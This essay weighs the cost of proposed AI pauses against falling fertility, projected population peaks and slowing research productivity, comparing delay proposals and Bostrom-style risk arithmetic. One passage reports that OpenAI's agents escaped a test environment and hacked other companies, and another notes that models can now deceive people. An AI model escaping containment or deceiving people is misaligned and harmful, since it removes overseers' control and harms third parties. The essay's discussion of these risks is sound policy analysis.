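# Short AI Delays and Slow Population Decline: What Waiting Costs

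## How fast population and research are slowing, and how long the proposed AI delays would last

Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and heads of AI companies have proposed delaying advanced artificial intelligence (AI) so that safety work can catch up. Frontier AI means the most capable systems of the day, and an AI delay is any deliberate postponement of more capable ones. A pause is a stop to frontier development that is meant to end on a set date or when a condition is met. A halt is a stop with no planned end, or a pause that in practice never ended.

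Birth rates have fallen almost everywhere, the world's population will probably start to shrink within this century, and research yields less per researcher than it used to. Some people conclude that civilization is running short of the people who produce progress, and they object to delaying AI because it could do some of the work. Population and research change over decades, while most proposed delays would last months or years. But a few of the proposals run to decades or have no end date, and demographers disagree by about thirty years on when the population will peak.

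### Fertility, replacement and momentum

Demographers usually measure births with the total fertility rate, which is the sum of the birth rates of women at each age from 15 to 44 in a single year (Center for Retirement Research, 2026). It estimates how many children a woman would have if she experienced that year's birth rates at each of those ages. The rate can mislead when people change the timing of their children. If many women have a first child at 32 instead of 27, the rate falls for some years even though their families end up the same size.

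The replacement rate is the fertility rate at which a population keeps its size in the long run, leaving migration aside. In rich countries it is about 2.1 children per woman. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania gave two reasons why it is above 2 in an interview with the journalist Derek Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. Parents have about 105 boys for every 100 girls, so it takes 205 births to produce 100 daughters. Some of those daughters then die before having children of their own, which raises the rate from 2.05 to about 2.1. The rate is higher in poor countries because more children die there.

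A country with many young adults can keep growing for decades after its fertility drops below replacement, because many of its people are of childbearing age and few are old. Demographers call this demographic momentum. Fernández-Villaverde gives the example of a couple who have one child while all four of their own parents are alive. The couple hasn't replaced itself, but the family has grown from six people to seven, and it will shrink only when the grandparents die.

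The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* attributes about 1.4 billion people, or 79 percent of the population growth it expects up to 2054, to momentum alone. It expects the number of women aged roughly 15 to 49 to rise from nearly 2.0 billion to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s, then fall. Momentum can also prolong population decline. In 18 countries and areas, the UN expects decline to continue through 2054 even if fertility recovers substantially, because the population is now so old that too few potential mothers are left.

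### Two dates for the peak

In the UN's 2024 central projection, the world's population grows from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN put the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent in 2013, and it expects about 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade earlier. These are still the latest official figures. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), expected a new edition in July 2026, but in late October the UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

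In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, as Aris (2026) reported in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. That is some thirty years earlier and 1.3 billion people lower than the UN's central projection.

The UN's central series puts world fertility at about 2.23 in 2026. According to the news summary *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, the two economists corrected that series with newer birth counts, which were lower than the UN had assumed in countries including Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines, and got 2.19 at most. They also recalculated the global replacement threshold and got about 2.2 instead of 2.1. On those numbers humanity is already below replacement, whereas Aris writes that the crossing is still two decades away in the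 UN's central projection. Part of that gap probably comes from the choice of threshold, since 2.23 is much closer to 2.2 than to 2.1.

The exact year is uncertain. In the interview with Thompson, Fernández-Villaverde dated the crossing to 2023 and the peak to 2055, and the paper's dates for both differ slightly. The two economists warn that a difference of a few hundredths of a child is smaller than the likely error in the data, particularly for parts of Africa, where they suspect official figures overstate births.

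The two peaks differ because they assume different paths for future fertility. The world's population will reach 10.3 billion only if fertility falls slowly and, where it is already very low, levels off or recovers a little. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see no sign of levelling off. They fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and territories that splits each one's fertility into a shared trend and a country-specific trend. The shared trend peaked in 1978. The country-specific trends now account for most of the change, and 219 of them point downwards, with none flattening out. The steepest declines are in low- and middle-income countries, which forecasters had counted on to keep the average up. The fertility rate in 2025 was about 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.52 in Brazil.

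Past fertility recoveries give the UN's path little support. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) follows 55 low-fertility countries. After bottoming out, 40 of these countries saw a rise of 0.2 births per woman or more. Much of that rise came from women having children they had postponed. In 32 of the 40, the rate has since dropped back below 1.5. Fertility in more than half of the 55 is now at or below the lowest level it had reached by 2006.

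No one knows how to raise fertility again, partly because no one has settled why it fell. *Terra Incognita* rejects the usual explanations as insufficient and offers only a conjecture, "modernity itself", according to the abstract reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) says the mechanism makes childlessness cheap and a third child expensive. Because children come in whole numbers, a modest increase in the number of couples who stop at one child can lower a generation's fertility from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman. Singapore's rate dropped from 0.97 in 2024 to 0.87 in 2025, and the country has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year.

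Fernández-Villaverde also attributes the gap to the history of the UN's Population Division, which he says grew up around fears of a population explosion and finds it hard to announce the opposite. That is a guess about motives, and the UN's forecast errors are better evidence that its projections are too high. UN demographers expected 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but the country recorded 230,000. Aris reports that births across 37 countries with recent data were 9.3 percent below the UN's projection.

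China's low fertility did much to bring the UN's projected peak forward, but its latest figures are more mixed. Its birth rate in 2025 was 5.6 per 1,000 people. The UN's central projection had been 6.2 and its low scenario 4.7, so the actual rate was well below the central projection but closer to it than to the low scenario. Wood Mackenzie, which reported these numbers, expected the next UN edition to lower its projections, but not as far as the low scenario. In that scenario, world population peaks at about 8.9 billion in 2053, close to what Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect, and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. It is therefore reasonable to expect a peak between the mid-2050s and the mid-2080s, and the earlier part of that range looks more likely than it did in 2024.

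### Where the decline has already begun

The United Nations counted 63 countries and areas, with 28 percent of the world's people, whose populations had peaked before 2024. China, Germany, Japan and Russia are among them. China lost 3.4 million people in 2025. Germany's population fell by 0.1 percent to 83.5 million that year because immigration no longer made up for the shortage of births, dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* reported. The UN expects the 63 places together to lose 14 percent of their people and a third of their women of childbearing age over thirty years. In nearly all of them, the economic advantage of a youthful population with falling fertility has already ended.

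These national figures understate how far births have fallen in rich countries, because immigration offsets the decline. Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population* says that many high-income countries would be shrinking today without immigration. Fertility in the United States is about 1.57 births per woman, and its population keeps growing through this century in the UN's projections only because the UN assumes that enough people will keep moving there. Immigration can sustain one country's workforce for a long time, but it can't sustain the world's.

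The populations of 126 countries and areas will probably keep growing through 2054. In nine of them, including Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the UN expects the population to double or nearly double in thirty years. How quickly fertility falls in those places will largely determine which of the two peak dates is right.

### Why fewer people could mean fewer ideas

Many economists who study long-run growth worry about a smaller population because it would produce fewer new ideas, even though each person would have more land and resources. Unlike a loaf of bread, a vaccine formula or a better way to make steel can serve everyone at once without being used up. So the standard of living depends in the long run on the total stock of ideas, and the size of that stock depends on how many people have been adding to it.

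In *Baby Bust* (Gilson 2022), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a simple example to explain how population decline slows the growth of knowledge. Suppose that each person has one idea a year. A constant population then adds the same number of ideas every year, and people keep getting richer. If the population shrinks, it adds fewer ideas each year, and the stock of knowledge levels off. Jones doubts that better education could make up for a continuing decline, since a few well-educated people can't replace a billion who would have included an Einstein. He has turned this reasoning into a formal growth model and calls its pessimistic outcome the Empty Planet.

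Two of his qualifications matter when comparing this trend with an AI delay. In his model, living standards rise to some level and stay there. He also expects the slowdown to come gradually, over many decades, and says that by his calibration it is "not right around the corner". He names AI among the unknowns that could change the result.

The supply of people is only half of the concern, because each researcher also seems to achieve less. The standard evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They begin with an identity:

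$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

If the number of researchers rises by some factor while growth holds steady, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor. The number of "effective" researchers here is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that rising salaries don't count as extra research effort.

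Their best-known case is the computer chip. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35 percent a year, and the industry kept up roughly that pace from the early 1970s into the 2010s. Doing so took 18 times as many researchers at the end of that period as at the beginning, which means research productivity fell by nearly 7 percent a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity also fell in medicine and in work on crop yields. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that it halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

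"Productivity" is a debatable word here because it refers to percentage growth. A chip designer today looks less productive than one in 1971 by that measure, despite adding vastly more transistors in a year. The decline still matters for incomes, where people care about percentage growth. But the finding is about how much research it takes to sustain *exponential* progress, and research can keep producing useful things for a very long time while the growth rate falls.

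Countries have so far met the growing need for researchers by training and hiring a larger share of a growing population. They can keep raising that share for a while, but not forever, and once the working-age population shrinks, each further doubling of the number of researchers will be harder to achieve.

### How long the proposed delays would last

The shortest proposed AI delays last weeks or months rather than decades. They are also the most recent, and they come from inside the industry. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, this moves the start from November to January. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between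 training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on making future models more capable. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait of the same kind, 60 to 90 days, on all developers, and to give the government power to stop development temporarily for safety reasons.

These delays are short compared with the timescale of population decline, but Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had mentioned an extra year or two. He opposes anything like a full stop.

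The open letter that made the idea of an AI pause widely known asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it in March 2023.

By late 2026, people outside the AI companies were asking for much longer delays. In October, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired" pause. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the researchers, told Nautilus that the pause might last "maybe 10 years" (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*). Krueger (2026) also argues that a pause has to target the chips (*The midterms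 weren't really about data centers*).

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has delays of similar length in mind. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small takes "many years of slowdown", and that a year or two won't give anyone high confidence in how to align a superintelligent system, meaning how to make it reliably pursue what people intend. The group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations fail and China's government is determined to race, the group would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

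The campaign group ControlAI went further in *A Narrow Path* (2024), proposing measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) for 20 years. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, called on governments to ban such systems.

Other proposals set no end date. The signatories of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence want superintelligence prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, asks developers to stop until they have clear evidence that self-improving systems are safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, propose a treaty of unlimited duration.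 The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even they seem to favour building it eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long wait.

| Proposal | Stated length | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own waiting period (November 2026) | 14 days after each frontier-advancing model | The period runs out |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay (November 2026) | At least six weeks | Enough progress on safety and security |
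| Amodei's waiting period for all developers (November 2026) | 60 to 90 days | The period runs out |
| Open letter (March 2023) | At least six months | The period runs out; the signatories set only a minimum |
| Amodei's September 2026 essay | An extra year or two | Nothing to end: development continues at a slower pace |
| "Hardwired" pause (October 2026) | Maybe 10 years | The period runs out |
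| Lifland (December 2026) | Many years | High confidence in alignment, or failure to reach a deal |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | 20 years | The period runs out |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | None | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| Ralston (November 2026) | None | Clear evidence of safety |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Unlimited | No stated end |

The proposals in the table differ in what they would restrict as well as for how long. Under the hardwired pause, people would keep using every existing model. Ralston would let developers keep building specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and he expects those to save lives. Anthropic's 14-day rule blocks only one use of a new model. So a ten-year delay under one proposal could forgo fewer benefits than a five-year delay under another.

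A six-month delay is about a sixtieth of the time between now and the population peak that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect, and a still smaller fraction of the time until the UN's projected peak. A ten-year delay would last a third of the time until the earlier peak, and a twenty-year delay two-thirds. If research productivity keeps halving every 13 years, it will fall by between 2 and 3 percent in six months and by about two-thirds in twenty years. A ban that depends on scientific consensus could end before population growth or research productivity slows much, or it could last beyond both peaks, because nobody knows when, or whether, scientists will reach one.

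### Whose losses count

People propose these delays because launching a very capable AI system might kill humanity or permanently disempower it. The chance of this is called the catastrophe probability, and on this view a delay is valuable to the extent that it lowers that probability. Bostrom's simplest model treats the bad outcome as everyone's immediate death, which makes the arithmetic easier but leaves out futures in which people survive without any say in what happens to them.

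Waiting for advanced AI also carries background risk, the yearly chance of death or disaster that people face without it. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, some of which a well-behaved superintelligence might cure.

How to weigh one risk against the other depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist matter. Someone who is seventy today may not live through a twenty-year delay, and on this view that is a serious loss that no benefit to later generations can offset. The impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist in the future. Extinction is the worst outcome on this view because it removes all of those lives at once, and Bostrom showed in earlier work that even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

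How bad population decline is also depends on the choice of view. On the person-affecting view, a child who is never conceived has lost nothing, so a shrinking population is bad only insofar as it makes living people poorer or leaves them without care in old age. On the impersonal view, the billions of people missing from the low projection for 2100 may also be part of the loss.

"Delay" can mean Anthropic's 14 days or a treaty that never expires, so an estimate of what is lost by delaying is hard to use unless it includes the length of the delay.

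## The case that a delay of a few years costs little

Supporters of a short delay argue that extinction would destroy so much that even a tiny cut in its probability is worth years of waiting. They also expect population decline and slowing research to do most of their damage decades from now, so AI can arrive a few years late and still help. In the meantime, people can keep using existing models while developers hold back more capable ones.

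### What one percentage point of risk is worth

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked how much humanity loses for each year it delays settling the part of the universe it can reach. He was writing about advanced technology in general rather than AI in particular.

He began by counting the lives that could exist. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly $10^{13}$ stars. With technologies that engineers have already outlined, each star could power about $10^{42}$ computer operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps $10^{17}$. If simulated people count as people, the number who could live in the supercluster at once is

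$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay forgoes $10^{38}$ lives, or roughly $10^{29}$ every second. The estimate is smaller for readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person. Bostrom supposed that ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, in which case each second of delay still forgoes more than ten trillion lives.

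So far this argument favors speed, since settling the supercluster one second earlier would do more good than almost any charity. Bostrom then considered the chance that settlement never happens. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically delay settlement only by years or decades, losing the whole future is far worse than starting it late. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth "a delay of over 10 million years".

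He gave no derivation, but a simple one reproduces the figure. Suppose that a settled future would last $T$ years, all equally good, and that humanity has a probability $p$ of reaching it. A delay of $d$ years shortens that future but raises the probability by $\Delta$. The delay breaks even when

$$(p+\Delta)(T-d) = pT, \quad \text{so} \quad d = \frac{\Delta\,T}{p+\Delta}$$

If $T$ is a billion years and $\Delta$ is 0.01, then $d$ is at least ten million years, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the chance of survival rises from 80 to 81 percent, $d$ is about 12 million years.

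The same formula gives the break-even risk reduction for a short delay, which is how much the probability of catastrophe must fall to make up for the harm the delay does. For a two-year delay it is at most one in 500 million, and almost any useful safety work would reduce the risk by at least that much.

This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a good year in the distant future counts as much as a good year now. Bostrom said that his view of the waste could still hold with some discounting of future goods, but the figure of ten million years doesn't hold with much. If each year counts 1 percent less than the year before, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent is worth a delay of only about 15 months. Utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting, as Bostrom noted, since it treats people as less important because they live later. The second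 assumption is that the future has a fixed end, so a late start makes it shorter. The philosopher Toby Ord has worked out what changes if the end isn't fixed.

Bostrom's arithmetic also counts against any delay that makes catastrophe more likely. If waiting lets a less careful developer build advanced AI first, and this raises the risk by even one in a million, the loss outweighs anything a few years' difference in timing could gain or lose. For someone who accepts his premises, a short delay's effect on the risk matters far more than its length.

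### If only living people count

The figure of ten million years depends almost entirely on counting people who don't exist yet. Someone who holds the person-affecting view doesn't count those people, and Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that this changes the answer.

He first supposed that no one alive today will live to benefit from the settlement of space. In that case, extinction would deprive each living person of the rest of an ordinary life, which he put at about 40 years on average. He thought preventing this would be very important but would not override everything else, since the loss is roughly as large as those from poverty, hunger and disease. On his figure, reducing the risk by one percentage point gives each living person an expected 0.4 more years of life, or about five months.

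He then supposed that some living people might survive long enough to benefit, perhaps because researchers learn to stop ageing. He thought it unwise to put the chance of this below 1 percent. Those people would gain an enormous amount if the technology came before they died. A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age while waiting, and speed becomes as important as safety.

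In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom's recent paper on the timing of superintelligence, which counts only existing people and mostly favours an early launch. He objects that living people care about more than their own well-being. He himself cares about future generations, which a calculation based on the length and quality of his own life leaves out. He also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He has no survey to support this, but he is surely right that many people want their descendants to have a future.

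Counting that wish gives future generations back some of their weight, though far less than ten million years' worth. Häggström also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. This demand concerns who may take the risk, so it would stand even if Bostrom's calculations were right.

Someone who counts only living people can still favour a short delay if it reduces the risk noticeably, but a reduction of one in 500 million is too small.

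### A problem that takes decades to build

To make up for a shrinking population, AI must arrive before the shortage of researchers becomes severe. Suppose that world population peaks in 2056, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect, and that a two-year delay moves AI capable of serious research from 2030 to 2032. It would still arrive 24 years before the peak. Even if it then took twenty years to spread through laboratories and factories, it could arrive as late as 2036 and still be in wide use by the peak.

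The value of having AI at all is different from the value of having it this year. If Jones is right that living standards will eventually stop rising in a world with a shrinking population, a technology that prevents this is worth a great deal. The loss from a two-year delay is two years of that technology's help, plus any lasting damage done in the meantime. At the rate Bloom and his co-authors estimated for the United States, research productivity falls by about a tenth in two years, and countries can probably still make up for that by adding researchers.

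This reply applies only to people who want AI soon because of population decline, not to those who want it soon because it might cure diseases that are killing people now. It will also be as strong an argument next year as it is this year, so anyone who relies on it needs some other reason to stop waiting. Otherwise, a series of two-year delays, each of which does little harm, could continue until population decline has become a serious problem.

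### What people can do with the AI they have

Under most of the proposed delays, people would keep using models already released. Anthropic's slowdown has roughly followed this pattern so far. The company is delaying pretraining while continuing small-scale research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and two more models in November. But Anthropic is also withholding new frontier models from general release until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). So a slowdown can also keep finished models from the public.

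Existing AI still has a lot of room to spread. The share of US firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that pace, AI would reach half of American firms in four to five years. Large companies are further along. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), up from 27 percent a year earlier.

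The effects on output are much less impressive. In the same McKinsey survey, the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, from September 2026, describes a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang of software, where AI is unusually strong. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

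These results can support either side. The obstacle may lie in the organisations that use AI, because someone still has to review the code, decide what to build and find customers for it. More capable models would then run into the same obstacle, and a delay would give firms time to catch up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, where he says he thinks that moving resources from raw capabilities to safety work would lead to wider use of AI and higher sales. Alternatively, firms may get little out of current models because these aren't yet reliable enough to work alone, in which case firms would lose out if better ones were delayed. Surveys of adoption can't show which explanation is right. It would help to know whether the gap between code written and software released narrows as models improve.

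### Whether growth could pass 5 percent with AI frozen

Some people in online debates about pausing AI make the stronger claim that economic growth would still rise well above 5 percent a year if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, because engineers would keep adapting it to robots and other uses. Even with a pause, robots might replace at least a tenth of manual labour by 2030.

The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year and the American economy by about 2 percent, so existing AI would have to add two or three percentage points every year. Under Hulten's theorem, a rough rule economists use to check such claims, total output rises by about the amount saved when a technology makes a task cheaper. Suppose that manual work earns a fifth of national income. If robots took over a tenth of that work by 2030 and cost nothing to build or run, they would save 2 percent of output, or add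 about 0.7 points to annual growth over three years. The rest would have to come from office work, where the evidence from McKinsey and from software doesn't suggest gains of that size.

The design of the pause matters too. A pause that limits the supply of chips would slow robotics as well as frontier models, because developers train robots partly in simulation, which takes a lot of computing power. It would probably slow robotics less, since a shortage of data holds robotics back more than a shortage of computing power does.

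A technology that stops improving also stops raising growth once everyone has adopted it. To keep world growth at 5 percent instead of 3, AI at its 2027 level would have to make the economy about 6 percent larger than it would otherwise be after three years, and about a fifth larger after ten. A 6 percent gain in three years is conceivable, but nothing in the 2026 evidence suggests it will happen.

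Supporters of a short delay only need the economy to do nearly as well during the delay as it would have done with new models, even if it grows by less than 5 percent.

### If the benefits need more capable systems

The economic loss from a delay depends on what those new models could do. If they added half a percentage point to annual growth, a two-year delay would leave output about 1 percent lower than it would have been. In simple growth models, growth rises tenfold or more if AI becomes able to replace human labour in general. If growth were 30 percent a year instead of 3, the same delay would leave output about 37 percent lower.

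If the cures people hope for need systems much more capable than today's, keeping today's systems running also does little to reduce the harm of waiting for them.

Supporters of a delay can reply that a model able to replace most human workers might also escape human control. Anyone who counts forgoing 30 percent growth as a cost of waiting also has to count the probability of catastrophe that comes with that growth. Supporters can also exempt specialised systems such as AlphaFold from a delay, as Ralston does. And the slow uptake of current AI gives some reason to doubt that any model, however capable, would transform the economy within two years of its release.

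These replies are reasonable, but continuing to use existing AI limits the losses from a delay only for benefits that existing AI can provide. For other benefits, a delay can be justified only by the risk it averts.

### How supporters of short delays count the cost

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that is the largest public show of support for slowing AI from inside the industry. Mowshowitz, who reprints it in full, counted 1,224 signatories. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they don't discuss what a slowdown would cost.

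In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied signatories' comments from the statement's website, and a few of these comments address the cost of slowing down. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that there is "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". He gave no argument for this, and it can't be right if AI has any of the benefits his company expects. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, was more careful. She signed because she wants the tools to exist before a crisis, but warned that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good, for instance by setting arbitrary thresholds that miss the real risks and stifle innovation.

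Some supporters of slower AI development think it needn't lose any time. Rao (2026) sums up this view in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." At least one incident supports it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A more careful developer might have avoided that interruption. But one accident doesn't show that care generally saves as much time as it takes, and it can hardly show this for a delay of several years.

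In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes the most developed argument for a short delay. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can learn about alignment by studying them. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

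Amodei says much less about the cost. He says that coordinated pacing would give developers an extra year or two without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead in AI. In arguing for that extra time, he doesn't estimate how much medical progress or economic growth it would delay.

Amodei's own forecasts suggest that a lot could be lost by waiting. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and an extra year or two would lengthen that wait by 10% to 40%. Häggström describes an earlier essay in which Amodei imagined a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. At that speed, each year of delay would postpone ten years of ordinary progress. Amodei doesn't take such waits lightly, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He evidently thinks the added safety is worth the wait, but that is a judgement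 about the benefit of waiting, and it doesn't make the loss small.

Amodei's claim about the American lead depends on how much coordination there is. By his own account, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a delay of a year or two would use up that lead unless China also slowed down or found it harder to catch up. He is counting partly on making it harder for China to catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to protect American models better against theft.

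Anthropic has been more specific about how delay hurts its own business. In its October 2026 prospectus, it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, Tech Trenches reports. That month, Amodei also wrote that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably used up much of a lead of several months. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. These losses are real, but they are a poor guide to what society loses, since customers can buy from a rival that didn't wait. If every company waits together, the companies keep their relative positions but customers go without.

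Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) opens by arguing that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, so the choice is about more than whether to build it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that this opening asserts AI's great potential more than it argues for it. Amodei still relies on that potential when he rejects a full stop, calling it infeasible and undesirable partly because of AI's "great benefits" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). He therefore seems to accept that a long enough delay would forgo large benefits.

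## The case that every year of delay is expensive

Opponents of a delay try to estimate the benefits that Amodei does not quantify. Some count the people who will die while they wait for cures that AI could have found. Others count the income a country never earns after one year of slower growth, or point to ageing countries that are already losing workers. Only the argument about workers depends on population decline, since deaths and lost income would matter just as much if the population were growing.

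### 62 million deaths a year

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing, launching it a year later would mean tens of millions more deaths. Bostrom concludes that humanity has no safe option, because going without the technology is dangerous too. He compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

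A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence responds to Josh Cason, who had raised these deaths on Twitter as an objection to an AI moratorium. The writer wants developers to move a lot slower but calls the objection important. The post uses a slightly lower figure, 150,000 deaths a day or about 55 million a year. The post argues that anyone who thought medicine might cure cancer by 2200 should see a good chance of a cure within years of AI being able to do human researchers' work.

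A delay doesn't cost a life for every person who dies while it lasts. Most of those people would have died anyway, because no cure would have been ready for them. The people who lose are those who die later, of something that medicine would have beaten by then. Let $s(t)$ be the number of deaths that AI-designed treatments prevent in year $t$. It starts at zero and levels off at $S$ once everyone has access. If a delay moves the whole introduction back by $d$ years, the total loss is

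$$\int \big[s(t) - s(t-d)\big]\,dt = d \times S$$

The speed of the introduction drops out. If the treatments eventually prevent half of the world's present deaths, a one-year delay costs 31 million lives, whether hospitals take five years to adopt them or thirty. A slow introduction only moves the loss further into the future. (A "life" here is a death put off, perhaps by a few years and perhaps by centuries.)

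A slow introduction of cures does matter to someone who counts only people alive today. If cures take thirty years to reach patients, most of today's seventy-year-olds will die without them whether or not AI is delayed, and some of the patients an earlier launch would save haven't been born yet.

Today's low birth rates hardly affect this argument. The number of deaths each year depends mostly on how many people were born sixty to ninety years earlier, so that number will probably rise for decades as the large generations of the late twentieth century grow old.

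In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter treated falling birth rates as evidence that most people care far more about themselves and their living relatives than about distant descendants. If so, a calculation that counts only living people would come close to what the public wants. Another commenter pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such projects than on amenities for the present population, and often leave later generations with large debts.

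Low fertility is weak evidence that people don't care about the future. A couple with one child may care enormously about that child and any grandchildren. Fernández-Villaverde's explanation, that modern life makes a third child expensive, also doesn't require anyone to be indifferent to the future. People evidently give the future less weight than the present, but that doesn't mean they are indifferent to whether humanity survives.

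People also disagree about whether a pause would *harm* the people who die or only fail to help them. If a scientist retires a year before finding a cure, most people would say that the disease killed the patients who died that year. Opponents of a pause answer that a government which forbids the research is more like someone who holds a surgeon at gunpoint to prevent an operation. The distinction affects who has to justify themselves, since most people demand stronger reasons for harming someone than for failing to help. But it doesn't change the number of deaths, and the surgeon comparison leaves out the possibility that AI will kill everyone, including people who weren't sick.

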